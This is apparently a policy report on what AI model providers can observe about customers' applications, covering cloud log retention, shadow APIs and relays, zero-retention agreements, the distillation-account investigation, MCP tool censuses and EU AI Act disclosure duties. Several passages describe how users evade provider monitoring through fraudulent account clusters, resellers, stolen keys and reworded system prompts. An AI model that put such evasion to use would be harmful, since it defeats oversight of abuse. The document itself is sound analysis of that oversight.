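So far, the CV firm has bought its model directly from the model's maker, through an account in its own name. Many integrators instead buy through a cloud platform, routing service or reseller, and some have agreements that the provider will keep no prompts. In these cases, the provider may lack the customer's name, its text, or both.

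### Who holds the logs on cloud platforms

A company that already rents servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google can usually rent a model there too and pay for both on one bill. Who can read the company's requests depends on the cloud and sometimes on the model.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies through its Amazon Bedrock service. It runs each company's models in separate accounts that the company can't access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS's *Data retention* confirms that model providers do not receive prompts or outputs. If the CV firm used Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic would never see the firm's requests, so it could not use them to answer any of the five questions. It might know how much Bedrock customers spent on each Claude model, but not what they had built.

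AWS is in a better position because it has the customer's account and sometimes the text of prompts and outputs. Anthropic requires human review for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so AWS keeps them for up to 30 days for those models and may read them. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, as its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains, and it keeps none for Claude Opus 4.8.

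These terms can change quickly. InfoQ (2026) reported that when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS warned customers that using it would send their data outside AWS's security boundary. Anthropic said on its help page that the data would stay in AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, pointed out that both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data on AWS's servers. By late November, AWS had replaced the setting that allowed sharing with one that allows only its own staff to review the text. Anthropic may therefore have gained and lost the ability to see these customers' data within six months, without any of them changing their products.

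Microsoft's Foundry platform handles OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differently. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, monitors them for abuse, and does not give OpenAI access to prompts or outputs. Anthropic runs the Claude service, even on Microsoft's servers. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic can review content that its safety systems flag, and it stores classifier scores, identifiers and billing data on its own systems.

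Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for models it labels "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and several of OpenAI's GPT models. Both Google and the model provider run automated tools on these logs. Google says customers must agree to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements can be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the data there. Claude Haiku, the kind of model the CV firm uses, is not on Google's list.

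| Route | Who monitors the text | Can the model provider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude or OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | No |
| Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service | Anthropic | Yes, as on its own API |
| OpenAI models in Foundry | Microsoft | No |
| Claude in Foundry | Anthropic | Yes, if its safety systems flag it |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google and Anthropic | Yes, for abuse monitoring |

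Large customers can often get more privacy than small ones. For its ordinary models, Google Cloud logs prompts only when a classifier finds something suspicious, and by default it exempts customers that have negotiated a master agreement. Microsoft lets some customers apply to switch off storage and human review. A bank that screens its own applicants might therefore be harder for a provider to observe than a small firm that sells a screening product.

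Cloud sales probably also skew the published usage figures. Anthropic's task statistics come from its own API, and Securosis says regulated companies and European organisations chose Bedrock to keep their data from model providers. If so, the statistics under-represent banks, hospitals and European employers, whose applications regulators may care about most.

### Routers and resellers

If a routing service such as OpenRouter forwards requests under its own key, the model provider receives their text but sees them all under one account. The provider can tell that a request asks the model to score a CV, but not which organisation sent it, unless the router passes on an identifier or the text contains the organisation's name.

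The application also becomes harder to infer because the account's bursts, daily rhythms and token counts now combine traffic from many unrelated products. The provider could try to separate them by grouping requests with the same system prompt or tool definitions. But if the router sent the CV firm's requests to Anthropic on Monday and to a cheaper host on Tuesday, the product would seem to have shut down overnight. Evidence about end users is weaker too, because two of the router's customers might identify different people by the same code.

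Some resellers reveal even less. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs. These services sell access to well-known models using their own credentials, operate in regions the official providers don't serve, and don't document where they send requests.

The researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. Of the 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched public code for the same web addresses and found 17 such services in 187 papers.

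Individuals with no transparent, verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and the other two took payment as companies. Twelve of the 17 published no terms of service, privacy policy or other legal document, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. The missing identities are a finding, but the undocumented routing is not, because the researchers used it to define a shadow API.

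Zhang and colleagues could check only public information and payment details. A model provider might know more about a reseller that has an account with it, but identifying the reseller would not identify its customers. The sample consists of services that researchers used, so it may not represent the services businesses choose.

Some requests may never reach the company whose model the customer paid for. The researchers tested 24 model offerings from three of the services with a fingerprinting method that compares a model's answers with those of known models, and 11 failed. At two services, the answers from "GPT-5" most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small, openly available Chinese model. The method was 96% accurate on test services the researchers set up themselves, so a mismatch is good evidence of substitution but not proof. If the match is right, OpenAI has no record of those requests,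 and a customer who said its product ran on GPT-5 would be wrong without knowing it.

### What relays do to a request

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a different group of resellers, which they call relays. A relay decrypts the customer's request, chooses where to send it, and can change the instructions before forwarding it. The provider therefore can't be sure that the integrator wrote the system prompt.

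In October 2026, the study covered 20 relays that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and the rest charged the same or more. The researchers asked each relay questions that the official models usually answer correctly and cheaper models often get wrong, then compared the answers with those from the official APIs.

Seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the other ten gave noticeably different answers from the official API for at least one model. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six services differed both times, while others had started or stopped differing. Changed instructions could also alter the answers, so a difference does not prove that a relay used another model. A relay could also substitute a model and still pass the test. In simulations where a related, cheaper OpenAI model replaced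 GPT-6 Astra for a quarter of the answers, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

The token counts are more useful for inferring applications. For one question, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while three relays reported about 4,400. Wu and colleagues say the relays may have added a system prompt or altered the accounting, but they could not see what the relays sent onwards. A fourth relay reported about 59,500 extra tokens for typical requests to Claude Opus 5. Its answers also mentioned disabled tools, which suggests that it adds instructions meant for a coding assistant to each request.

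If that wrapper reaches Anthropic, a CV sent through this relay would arrive as 2,900 tokens about a warehouse manager after nearly 60,000 tokens about programming. A classifier that read only the first 1,000 characters, as in the OpenRouter study, would probably label the request as coding. Even the first of the five questions, about the task, could then be answered wrongly.

The study can't confirm the March findings about operators' identities, because it kept the relays anonymous and did not examine who ran them. It also selected relays with public prices, English websites and card or PayPal payments, so its sample may be more respectable than the wider market.

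### Agreements to keep no prompts

Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider discards the text of a request after processing it. The provider still knows whose account sent the request and can count the tokens. It can also run a classifier on the text before discarding it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the company's real-time safety classifiers still apply to customers with such an agreement.

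The application is much harder to identify, because identifying it normally requires comparing many requests. The provider could still check whether each request assesses a job applicant, for example, and keep only a count. But it would have to decide what to check for in advance, nobody could verify the results against the original text, and the agreement might not permit the count. Details that appear only in the text, such as hints about who the end users are, would be lost.

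Anthropic argues that instant analysis is inadequate for detecting serious misuse because espionage and data extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests. Since June 2026, it has required 30 days' data retention by default for Fable 5 and other models of similar ability. Existing arrangements still apply to most other Claude models, including Haiku 5.5, which the CV firm uses.

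Many companies in regulated industries objected to the new rule. In September, Anthropic responded with a compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the text in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of it. Any warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the text. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the models with zero retention for their own internal applications.

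This arrangement makes it possible to analyse text without being able to keep it. In principle, the same system could count requests that assess job applicants and report only the total. But Anthropic designed it to look for signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and customers who joined to protect their privacy may not want their products counted.

### One product, several providers

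An application can also divide its work among models from different companies. Berry (2026) reported in *Data Risks* that some features of Microsoft 365 Copilot have used Claude by default since January 2026. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent lets customers choose Anthropic as the model provider. If a customer switched to Anthropic, its work would look new in Anthropic's traffic even though the product already existed.

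Suppose the CV firm used one company's model to extract job titles and dates from each CV, another's to score the results, and a third's to write emails to the applicants. The first provider would see document processing that could equally come from a payroll tool. The second would see the scores but not how the firm used them. Only the third would have any evidence of the consequences, because it would see hundreds of rejection emails.

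Each provider could correctly answer the question about the task, at least for its own share of the work, but none could reliably describe the whole application. Combining their records would make that possible, but they are competitors and would have to share their customers' confidential data.

### How Anthropic traced traffic to three companies

Providers can sometimes identify customers who have tried to hide. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude without permission to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation, which means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic said these campaigns violated its terms.

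Each account produced about 670 exchanges on average. If each vacancy attracted 300 applicants, the CV firm would pass that figure with its third vacancy. So the volume from a typical account need not have looked unusual, and an investigator would have had to connect the accounts to see the size of the operation.

Several kinds of evidence in this case are consistent with an effort to copy Claude's abilities. The campaigns used clusters of fraudulent accounts with a consistent technical set-up, according to TechInformed. The requests concentrated on Claude's strongest abilities, such as coding and using tools. MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. An ordinary business would usually test a new model before relying on it, whereas a company copying Claude's abilities would want the newest version immediately.

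None of these patterns contains a company's name, and the sign-up details of a fraudulent account are unreliable evidence of who owns it. To link a cluster of accounts to a particular company, an investigator generally has to compare the traffic with known facts about that company, such as its network addresses, employees or product launches. Other providers may hold some of this evidence, and Anthropic's response to the campaigns included plans to share data with other AI labs.

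The speed of MiniMax's switch does not indicate how long the investigation took. An investigation can easily outlast the stored text. If a campaign ran for three months and the provider deleted unflagged text after 30 days, an investigator who started at the end could read unflagged text from only the last 30 days. Account records and token counts might survive from the earlier months, but the investigator would learn much less from them about the purpose of the requests.

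Anthropic's conclusion answers the fifth question, about what happens to the output. Anthropic could reach this conclusion partly because training a model on Claude's answers takes a great many of them, covering the skills that the new model is supposed to learn. This use of the output therefore affects the requests, whereas sending a rejection email overnight does not.

The case is still an accusation by a competitor with a commercial interest. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report. Their training records would settle the matter, but Anthropic doesn't have access to them.

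### Why successful cases are a poor guide to ordinary customers

Companies publish investigations that reached a conclusion. Suppose a provider opens 100 investigations, identifies the right organisation in 20, accuses the wrong organisation in 5 and gives up on the rest. If it publishes its five most convincing cases, all five might be correct, although the provider succeeded only a fifth of the time. Outsiders could not calculate that success rate without knowing about the other 95.

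Suspected abuse also gives a provider a reason to spend weeks investigating one group of accounts. Nobody has much reason to investigate the CV firm, which pays its bills and breaks no rules. It would be easier to investigate in some ways, because it has no motive to use false names or spread its work across thousands of accounts. But if it bought access through Bedrock or a reseller, the provider might lack the evidence that would make the investigation easy.

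Misuse can also come from someone other than the account holder. Anthropic says that some attempted misuse involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. If someone stole the CV firm's key and used it to plan a cyberattack, the account would identify the firm but not the attacker. A sudden change in the account's activity might reveal the theft, but it could also mean that the firm had launched a new product.

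Limits on how logs may be used are another obstacle. Google Cloud keeps its Advanced AI logs solely to monitor for abuse, so a general survey of what customers have built would fall outside that purpose. When a cloud company finds something suspicious, it can ask the customer about it. AWS, for example, may email the account holder for information about how they use Bedrock, and it can suspend customers who don't reply.

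## What can be learned from public sources outside the API

The CV firm probably describes its product on a website, because it needs customers. It may also have an app, job adverts and some published code. Anyone can study these sources without a provider's logs, starting from a product or one of its components and working back towards the model.

### A census of tools for agents

The largest public collection covers tools that use MCP, an open standard that lets a developer write a tool once and use it with many models. An application connects to an MCP server, which offers one or more tools, and passes their definitions to the model. When the model calls a tool, the application forwards the call to the server.

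Developers publish thousands of these servers. Stein (2026) studied 177,436 public tools in *How are AI agents used?*, a paper for the UK government's AI Security Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI. The tools date from November 2024 to February 2026 and come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. Stein began with 73,338 possible servers and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries without clearly described tools.

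A language model then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or make plans, and action tools change something outside the model, such as a file or a bank balance. Human experts who sorted samples of the tools agreed with the model 81% of the time. Both of the CV firm's tools would probably count as action tools, although saving a score and rejecting an applicant have very different consequences.

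Stein estimated use by counting downloads from NPM and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the servers had download records.

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. The main cause was the popularity of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer.

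Software and IT tools made up 67% of the tools, and servers that mainly offered them received 90% of downloads. Tools for education, human resources and professional development together accounted for about 1% of tools and less than 1% of downloads.

### What a download leaves out

A download is evidence that a computer fetched a package, but it does not show whether an agent called any of the package's tools, which model the agent used, or what product the agent was part of. A company that tested its coding agent on 1,000 fresh virtual machines could cause 1,000 downloads in a morning, while many companies could use a server hosted online without causing any. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, not what companies rely on every day.

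The 65% figure needs particular care because NPM and PyPI count downloads of whole servers, so Stein assumed that each installation used every tool on the server once. If a server has one tool for reading files and nine for changing them, each download adds nine action uses, even if the agent only reads files. The rise is good evidence that developers are installing more tools that can change things, but much weaker evidence about how often agents use them.

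Just 13 servers received 79% of the NPM downloads, so mislabeling one popular server could noticeably change the result.

Another problem is that, for servers created before October 2025, Stein recorded the tools only once, on 1 October, and used that list for every month. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry and found that 51.1% of those with more than one version had changed what they advertised. If servers tended to gain action tools over time, Stein's early figure is too high, and the real rise was steeper.

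The number of published tools is an even weaker measure of use. According to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), most published servers can't simply be started. It cites a project that collected 64,611 servers and used AI agents to repair them, but got only 37,288 running.

Stein could partly check the downloads against Smithery, which counts uses of the servers it lists. IT tools make up 80% of those uses according to the paper's main text, and 65% or 75% according to its appendix. All three figures are below their 90% share of downloads, so downloads probably overstate how much agents work on software.

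Location data has similar limits. Stein estimates that about half of downloads came from the United States but gives 57% in the paper's conclusion, and puts China's share at 5% in one place and 11% in another. These figures cover only PyPI, which has mostly Western users. They also rely on the downloading computer's IP address, so an agent on a rented server would count towards the country where the data centre is.

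### A trial with financial authorities

These weaknesses matter less to a regulator who wants early warning of a new use. As part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, including the Bank of England, Stein tracked MCP servers that let agents make payments. A language model rated each server from 0 to 4:

- 0: no connection with payments
- 1: can only read payment information, such as an invoice
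- 2: can create a payment request or link
- 3: can pay through another company, such as PayPal
- 4: can pay directly, for example by sending cryptocurrency

Human experts agreed with the ratings 83% of the time. The number of servers that could carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. There was a trend towards direct cryptocurrency payments, which worry regulators because they are harder to reverse and receive less oversight.

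Public tools can appear months before the official product. A developer published a tool for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in January 2025, and an official version followed in April. An unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

None of the 1,578 servers is evidence that a payment took place. Stein suggests using the trend to decide which firms to interview and what usage data to request. A model provider could help then, because it can see whether its customers' agents call these tools, though it may not know whether the payment went through.

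### Why usage figures disagree

Stein also compared the MCP data with published figures from six AI services, using a US government list of occupational groups. Here are the shares for two of the groups:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Computer and mathematical | Office and administrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | Conversations | Jan–Sep 2024 | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT | Chat use | May 2024–Jun 2025 | 36.6% | 7.9% |
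| Claude.ai | Conversations | Nov 2025 | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Claude API | Requests | Nov 2025 | 51.7% | 15.1% |
| OpenRouter | Tokens | May–Nov 2025 | 58.0% | 3.0% |
| Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | Queries | Jul–Oct 2025 | 30.4% | 5.0% |
| Public MCP tools | Downloads | Nov 2024–Feb 2026 | 92.0% | 1.1% |

For every source except Bing Copilot, computer and mathematical work is the largest of the five groups that Stein lists separately, even though fewer than 2% of the world's workers have such jobs. Software also made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Software therefore dominates the use of agents in these sources, but estimates of its share range from about 30% to 92%.

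Much of that gap could arise because the sources count different things. Suppose 10 developers use a coding agent and 90 recruiters use the CV product. In a week, each developer's agent sends 100 requests of 20,000 tokens, makes two tool calls per request and installs five public MCP servers. For each recruiter, the CV product sends 50 requests of 3,000 tokens, makes one tool call per request and installs no MCP servers, because the CV firm wrote its own tools.

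| Unit | Developers | Recruiters | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Requests | 1,000 | 4,500 | 18% |
| Tool calls | 2,000 | 4,500 | 31% |
| Tokens | 20 million | 13.5 million | 60% |
| Downloads | 50 | 0 | 100% |

All five percentages describe the same 100 people in the same week.

The real data allow only two direct checks on how much the choice of unit matters. Computer and mathematical tools make up 66% of the MCP tools that developers publish but 92% of downloads, so counting downloads instead of published tools raises the share by 26 percentage points. For Comet, the share is 30.4% of queries and 28.8% of users, a difference of only 1.6 points. No similar comparison is available for the other sources, so we can't tell exactly how much of the remaining gap comes from units and how much from differences in customers, products and dates.

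The figures also depend on how the traffic is classified. Bing Copilot's low figure partly reflects Microsoft's method, which spreads general activities across many occupations. For the same month of Claude API traffic, Stein gives a computer and mathematical share of 51.7%, while Anthropic's own report gives 46%. Stein's office figure is higher by a similar proportion, which would make sense if Stein left out requests that matched no occupation.

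### Cataloguing products and asking their developers

Other researchers have catalogued whole products. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They used public documents and demonstrations, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four entries drew substantive comments.

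Nearly all the agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The exceptions mainly came from Chinese developers with their own models. A product's name therefore narrows down the likely providers but often doesn't show which one is in use, since nine of the agents let customers choose. Twenty of the agents supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

The Index is better evidence about what developers offer than about what customers do. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, uses only OpenAI models and lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't foresee every use of these agents, and the businesses can't inspect the model. OpenAI is further removed from the businesses than HubSpot is.

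To qualify for the Index, an agent had to be available to the public, suitable for general tasks, and either popular or made by a major company. The CV product would not qualify because it does only one task.

Surveys can reach specialised products. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, focusing on 86 systems in use or in pilot trials, and interviewed 20 development teams. Of the 69 systems with a recorded field of work, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services. These figures overlap because respondents could choose several fields.

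Finance looks far more important in the survey than in the MCP data, where business management, finance and customer service together received only 5% of server downloads. One likely reason is that the survey counts each system once, regardless of how many requests it handles.

The survey also covered things that a provider can rarely observe. The main users were the organisation's own employees in 52% of the systems and external customers in 40%. In 68% of systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues could ask the people who designed the process about human involvement, whereas Anthropic had to estimate it from transcripts.

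The interviews support some of the doubts about telemetry. Fifteen of the 20 systems didn't need to respond immediately, and some processed requests in overnight batches, so a burst of requests at 2 a.m. may come from ordinary office work. Ten of the teams split their products between several models.

Pan and colleagues recruited people through AI events, social media and their own contacts, and they advise against treating the results as estimates of how common each practice is. Some answers also come from very few systems. For instance, the finding that 59% of systems used more than one model is based on 22 responses.

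Surveys count developers or projects rather than API traffic. Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 Stack Overflow survey of more than 30,000 developers, which found that Claude Code (66%) and GitHub Copilot (59%) were the leading coding agents. They also cite an estimate that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects use coding agents. A developer can use both products and work on several projects, so neither set of figures can be converted into a share of API traffic.

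### Finding model calls inside apps

Researchers can also test a published app and watch where its requests go. In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with iPhone apps. They searched the US App Store for terms such as "GPT" and "AI writer", found 5,619 different apps and took a sample of 1,092. Six students tried these on their own phones and found 444 with AI features they could test. Testers then typed a set prompt into each app and recorded the traffic.

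Gao and colleagues found that 60 apps contacted a model provider directly, while 355 went through a server the developer controlled. Of the direct connections they broke down by provider, 42 went to OpenAI and seven to Google's Gemini. *LM-Scout* (2025) describes the same two routes in Android apps, based on a manual study of 181 apps.

What the provider can learn depends on whether an app contacts it directly or through the developer's server. In a direct request that Gao and colleagues reproduce, the technical header includes the app's name, which OpenAI could look up in the App Store. When the request comes from the developer's server, the provider may not see the app's name. An outside tester can still get some evidence of the model behind the app, because the server often passes on responses with the model's name or token counts attached. Gao and colleagues recognised the 355 indirect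 apps this way.

The study provides little information about business software because the researchers excluded 318 apps that they could not fully use, including those that required payment, an invitation code or a company login. A recruitment app for employers would probably have been excluded.

Published source code can reveal more about what happens after the model responds. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* examined 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub and found that only 37.2% could make a tool call wait for a person's approval. If the CV product were open source, a provider could check whether it had an approval step before sending rejections. But the code would not show whether an employer had switched that step off.

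### Matching public records to accounts

A provider could compare the tool definitions it receives with a public catalogue. For example, Stein's data include a server called base-mcp, with tools named `get_balance`, `send_transaction`, `deploy_contract` and `estimate_gas`. The four names together, with matching descriptions and inputs, would strongly suggest that an agent can send cryptocurrency, whereas any banking app might have a tool called `get_balance`. The provider could then count how often each account called `send_transaction`, which the download figures don't measure.

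Names alone would produce many false matches, because public MCP servers often reuse them. The catalogue would also need frequent updates. Kraishan found that 40.6% of servers with several versions had silently changed what they advertised, and 4.2% had moved their address to a different host while keeping the same registry identity. Even a correct match identifies only a component, such as a browser tool, which could belong to many products.

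It might be easier to start with a published product and look for its account. A provider could sign up for the CV product as an ordinary customer, upload an invented CV containing a unique phrase, and search its own traffic for the phrase. A match would identify the account that sent the request, even if the request came through the firm's server. The provider could then compare the account's system prompt with the product's website and with what a recruiter sees on screen.

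Each successful match would provide some of the ground truth that existing accuracy tests lack. A failed search would be harder to interpret, because the firm might use another company's model, buy access through Amazon Bedrock or have a zero data retention agreement. One account might also serve several products. The provider would need permission to search customers' text for this purpose.

### Tools that companies build for themselves

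If the haulage company built its own screening tool, it would have no reason to advertise the tool or put it in an app store, and the code would probably be private. The AI Agent Index excludes internal products by design, and a study of published apps would miss the tool because there would be no app to download.

Public collections of code and workflows have the same gap. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, for example, covers only automations that their creators chose to share, and the files don't include the model's output or what happened when the automation ran. If the haulage company's tool used a public MCP server to open CVs, it might add one download to the 14 million recorded in February 2026, but nothing about that download would suggest that the tool was for recruitment.

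A survey could find the haulage company's CV-screening tool only if the developer volunteered to take part. Internal tools like this may be common, since just over half of the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey mainly served employees. The model provider is more likely to notice one, because the system prompt and CVs may pass through its API. But it would still have to ask the company whether anyone reads the rejected applications.

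## What the EU AI Act requires to be disclosed, and to whom

If a model provider asked the haulage company whether anyone reads the rejected applications, the company could ignore the question. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document high-risk systems, report serious failures and enter many systems in a public database, but it rarely requires them to send this information to the company that developed the underlying model.

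*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of these duties from 27 July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows their current wording.

### Who counts as a provider

The Act uses "provider" for two kinds of company. One develops a general-purpose AI model (roughly, a foundation model) and puts it on the EU market. The other develops or commissions an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. In the CV-screening example, the model provider is the first kind, the software firm is the second, and the haulage company is a deployer.

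The software firm's product almost certainly counts as a high-risk system. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and EU data protection law counts automated evaluation of someone's performance at work as profiling. A firm that scores applicants' fit for a job would struggle to argue that it does no profiling.

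Under Article 25(1), a company can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. Suppose the haulage company has no screening product and sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank its applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk purpose, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The chatbot's developer stops being the provider of that particular system. A company can also become a provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system or putting its own name on one.

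The software firm is a provider without Article 25(1), because it built its own system around the model.

### Where each duty sends information

Here are the main disclosure duties, using the CV example where it fits:

| Article | Who informs whom | What they pass on | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25(1) | Nobody; it decides who takes on a provider's duties | Nothing | None |
| 25(2) | Developer of a general system to the company that gives it a high-risk purpose | Documentation, known failures, technical access | Down |
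| 25(4) | Model provider to software firm, by written agreement | Whatever the firm needs to comply | Down |
| 26(5) | Haulage company to software firm and, for risks and serious incidents, an authority | Problems in use | Up one link, and to authorities |
| 27 | Public bodies and some other deployers to an authority | Assessment of effects on people's rights | To authorities |
| 49 | Software firm to the EU database | Who sells the system and what it is for | To the public |
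| 53(1)(a) | Model provider to the authorities, on request | Technical documentation (Annex XI) | To authorities |
| 53(1)(b) | Model provider to integrators | What the model can and can't do (Annex XII) | Down |
| 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office | Serious incidents | To authorities |
| 72 | Deployers to software firm, where they supply data | How the system performs in use | Up one link |
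| 73 | Software firm to an authority | Serious incidents | To authorities |

Most of these duties send information down the chain or to an authority. Under Articles 26(5) and 72, some information also goes back up, but only as far as the software firm. None of these duties requires the firm to tell the model provider what it has built.

Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform "providers". In context, this means the provider of the high-risk system, not the model provider, because the deployer has to monitor the system using the system provider's instructions. Article 72 likewise concerns the provider of a high-risk system. A model provider would receive these reports only if it also sold the recruitment product.

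If Anthropic, for instance, launched a CV-screening product under its own name, employers would have to report problems to Anthropic, and Anthropic would report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems whose developer also made the model.

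### What the model provider tells its customers

Article 53(1)(b) requires a model provider to give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum, which covers the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can be integrated into, its acceptable use policy, its input and output formats, and some information about its training data. Annex XI requires more detail for the authorities, including how the provider trained the model and how much computing power that took.

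Both annexes require the model provider to describe what customers could build, but not to find out or list what they have built. The CV firm and the developer of a recipe app could therefore receive the same document.

That document may not be enough for the CV firm. Annex IV, which sets out the technical documentation for high-risk systems, requires the system's accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom customers will use it. A general description of a model is unlikely to cover how accurately it scores older warehouse managers, for example.

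### What a supplier agreement can reveal

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies covered, so a company that sells access to a model can no longer argue that the list excludes models. The European Union also made breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines.

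The agreement concerns what the model provider gives the CV firm, but negotiating it could reveal a lot about the firm's product. If the firm asked how the model's scores vary with an applicant's age, the provider could easily guess what the firm was selling. If it asked for the provider's logs of certain requests, it would also show the provider which part of the firm's traffic belonged to a high-risk system.

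A large model provider could avoid most of these conversations by offering every customer the same terms, with a standard package of documents for anyone building a high-risk system. The CV firm could accept the terms and download the package without saying why. Whether standard terms would satisfy Article 25(4) probably depends on whether the package contains everything the firm needs.

In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) examines how these agreements could work. He wrote it shortly before the EU adopted the Omnibus. He argues that a supplier should have to answer a request only if the information is necessary for a specific legal duty, and he wants guidance on when suppliers can ask customers to justify their requests. This would protect suppliers from speculative questions and require some customers to explain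 their products.

Schnurr notes that a supplier may not know that its model is part of a high-risk system, especially if it sold the model through another company. He recommends that each company deal with its direct supplier, which would then ask its own supplier for anything it lacked. This is practical because a small software firm may not know every company whose technology it relies on. But if the CV firm bought its model through a cloud platform, the platform would receive the firm's questions and could pass them on without naming the firm.

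A supplier might prefer not to serve customers with high-risk uses. Under Article 25(2), the developer of a general system owes no help to a company that gives the system a high-risk purpose if the developer has clearly ruled out such a change. Article 25(4) has no such exception. Schnurr proposes one that would let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms. The exception would not protect a supplier that had a contract for the high-risk system if its conduct or the circumstances showed that it knew about and accepted the use.

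This proposal would give model providers a reason not to look too closely at their traffic. If a provider's classifier labelled an account "CV screening" and the provider kept serving it, the label could become evidence that the provider knew about the use. Customers would also have a reason to be less open. A CV-screening firm whose supplier banned high-risk uses might choose another supplier or remove the word "recruiters" from its system prompt.

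CERRE received support or input for this work from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, some of which would benefit from narrower duties on suppliers. Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the paper's conclusions.

### Customers that modify the model

Some customers fine-tune a model, training it further on their own examples. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, considers who then has to keep the model's documentation up to date.

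According to Commission guidelines, a customer becomes the provider of a new model if it changes the original significantly. One sign of this is using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, which few customers would come close to doing. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that below that level the original provider normally remains responsible, even though fine-tuning can introduce biases that the provider doesn't know about.

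Orrick concludes that the Act does not require those who modify a model to give information to its original provider. It advises providers to use their contracts to require prompt reports of any fine-tuning, secure a right to audit customers and limit what customers may change.

Orrick published this analysis before the Omnibus, but the Omnibus added no duty to inform the model provider. The reasoning also seems to apply to the CV firm. If a company that has changed the model doesn't have to give its provider any information, it would be odd if a company that only sends requests to the model did. Article 25(4) requires the CV firm and the model provider to reach an agreement, but it doesn't list anything that the CV firm has to disclose.

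### How far an employer's report travels

The haulage company will know things about the product that neither the software firm nor the model provider can see. Article 26(5) requires it to monitor the system. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the software firm or distributor, as well as the authority that supervises such products. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the software firm immediately, and then the authority.

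Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against applicants could count. Under Article 73, the software firm normally has up to 15 days to report an incident to the authority in the country where it happened. It must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem.

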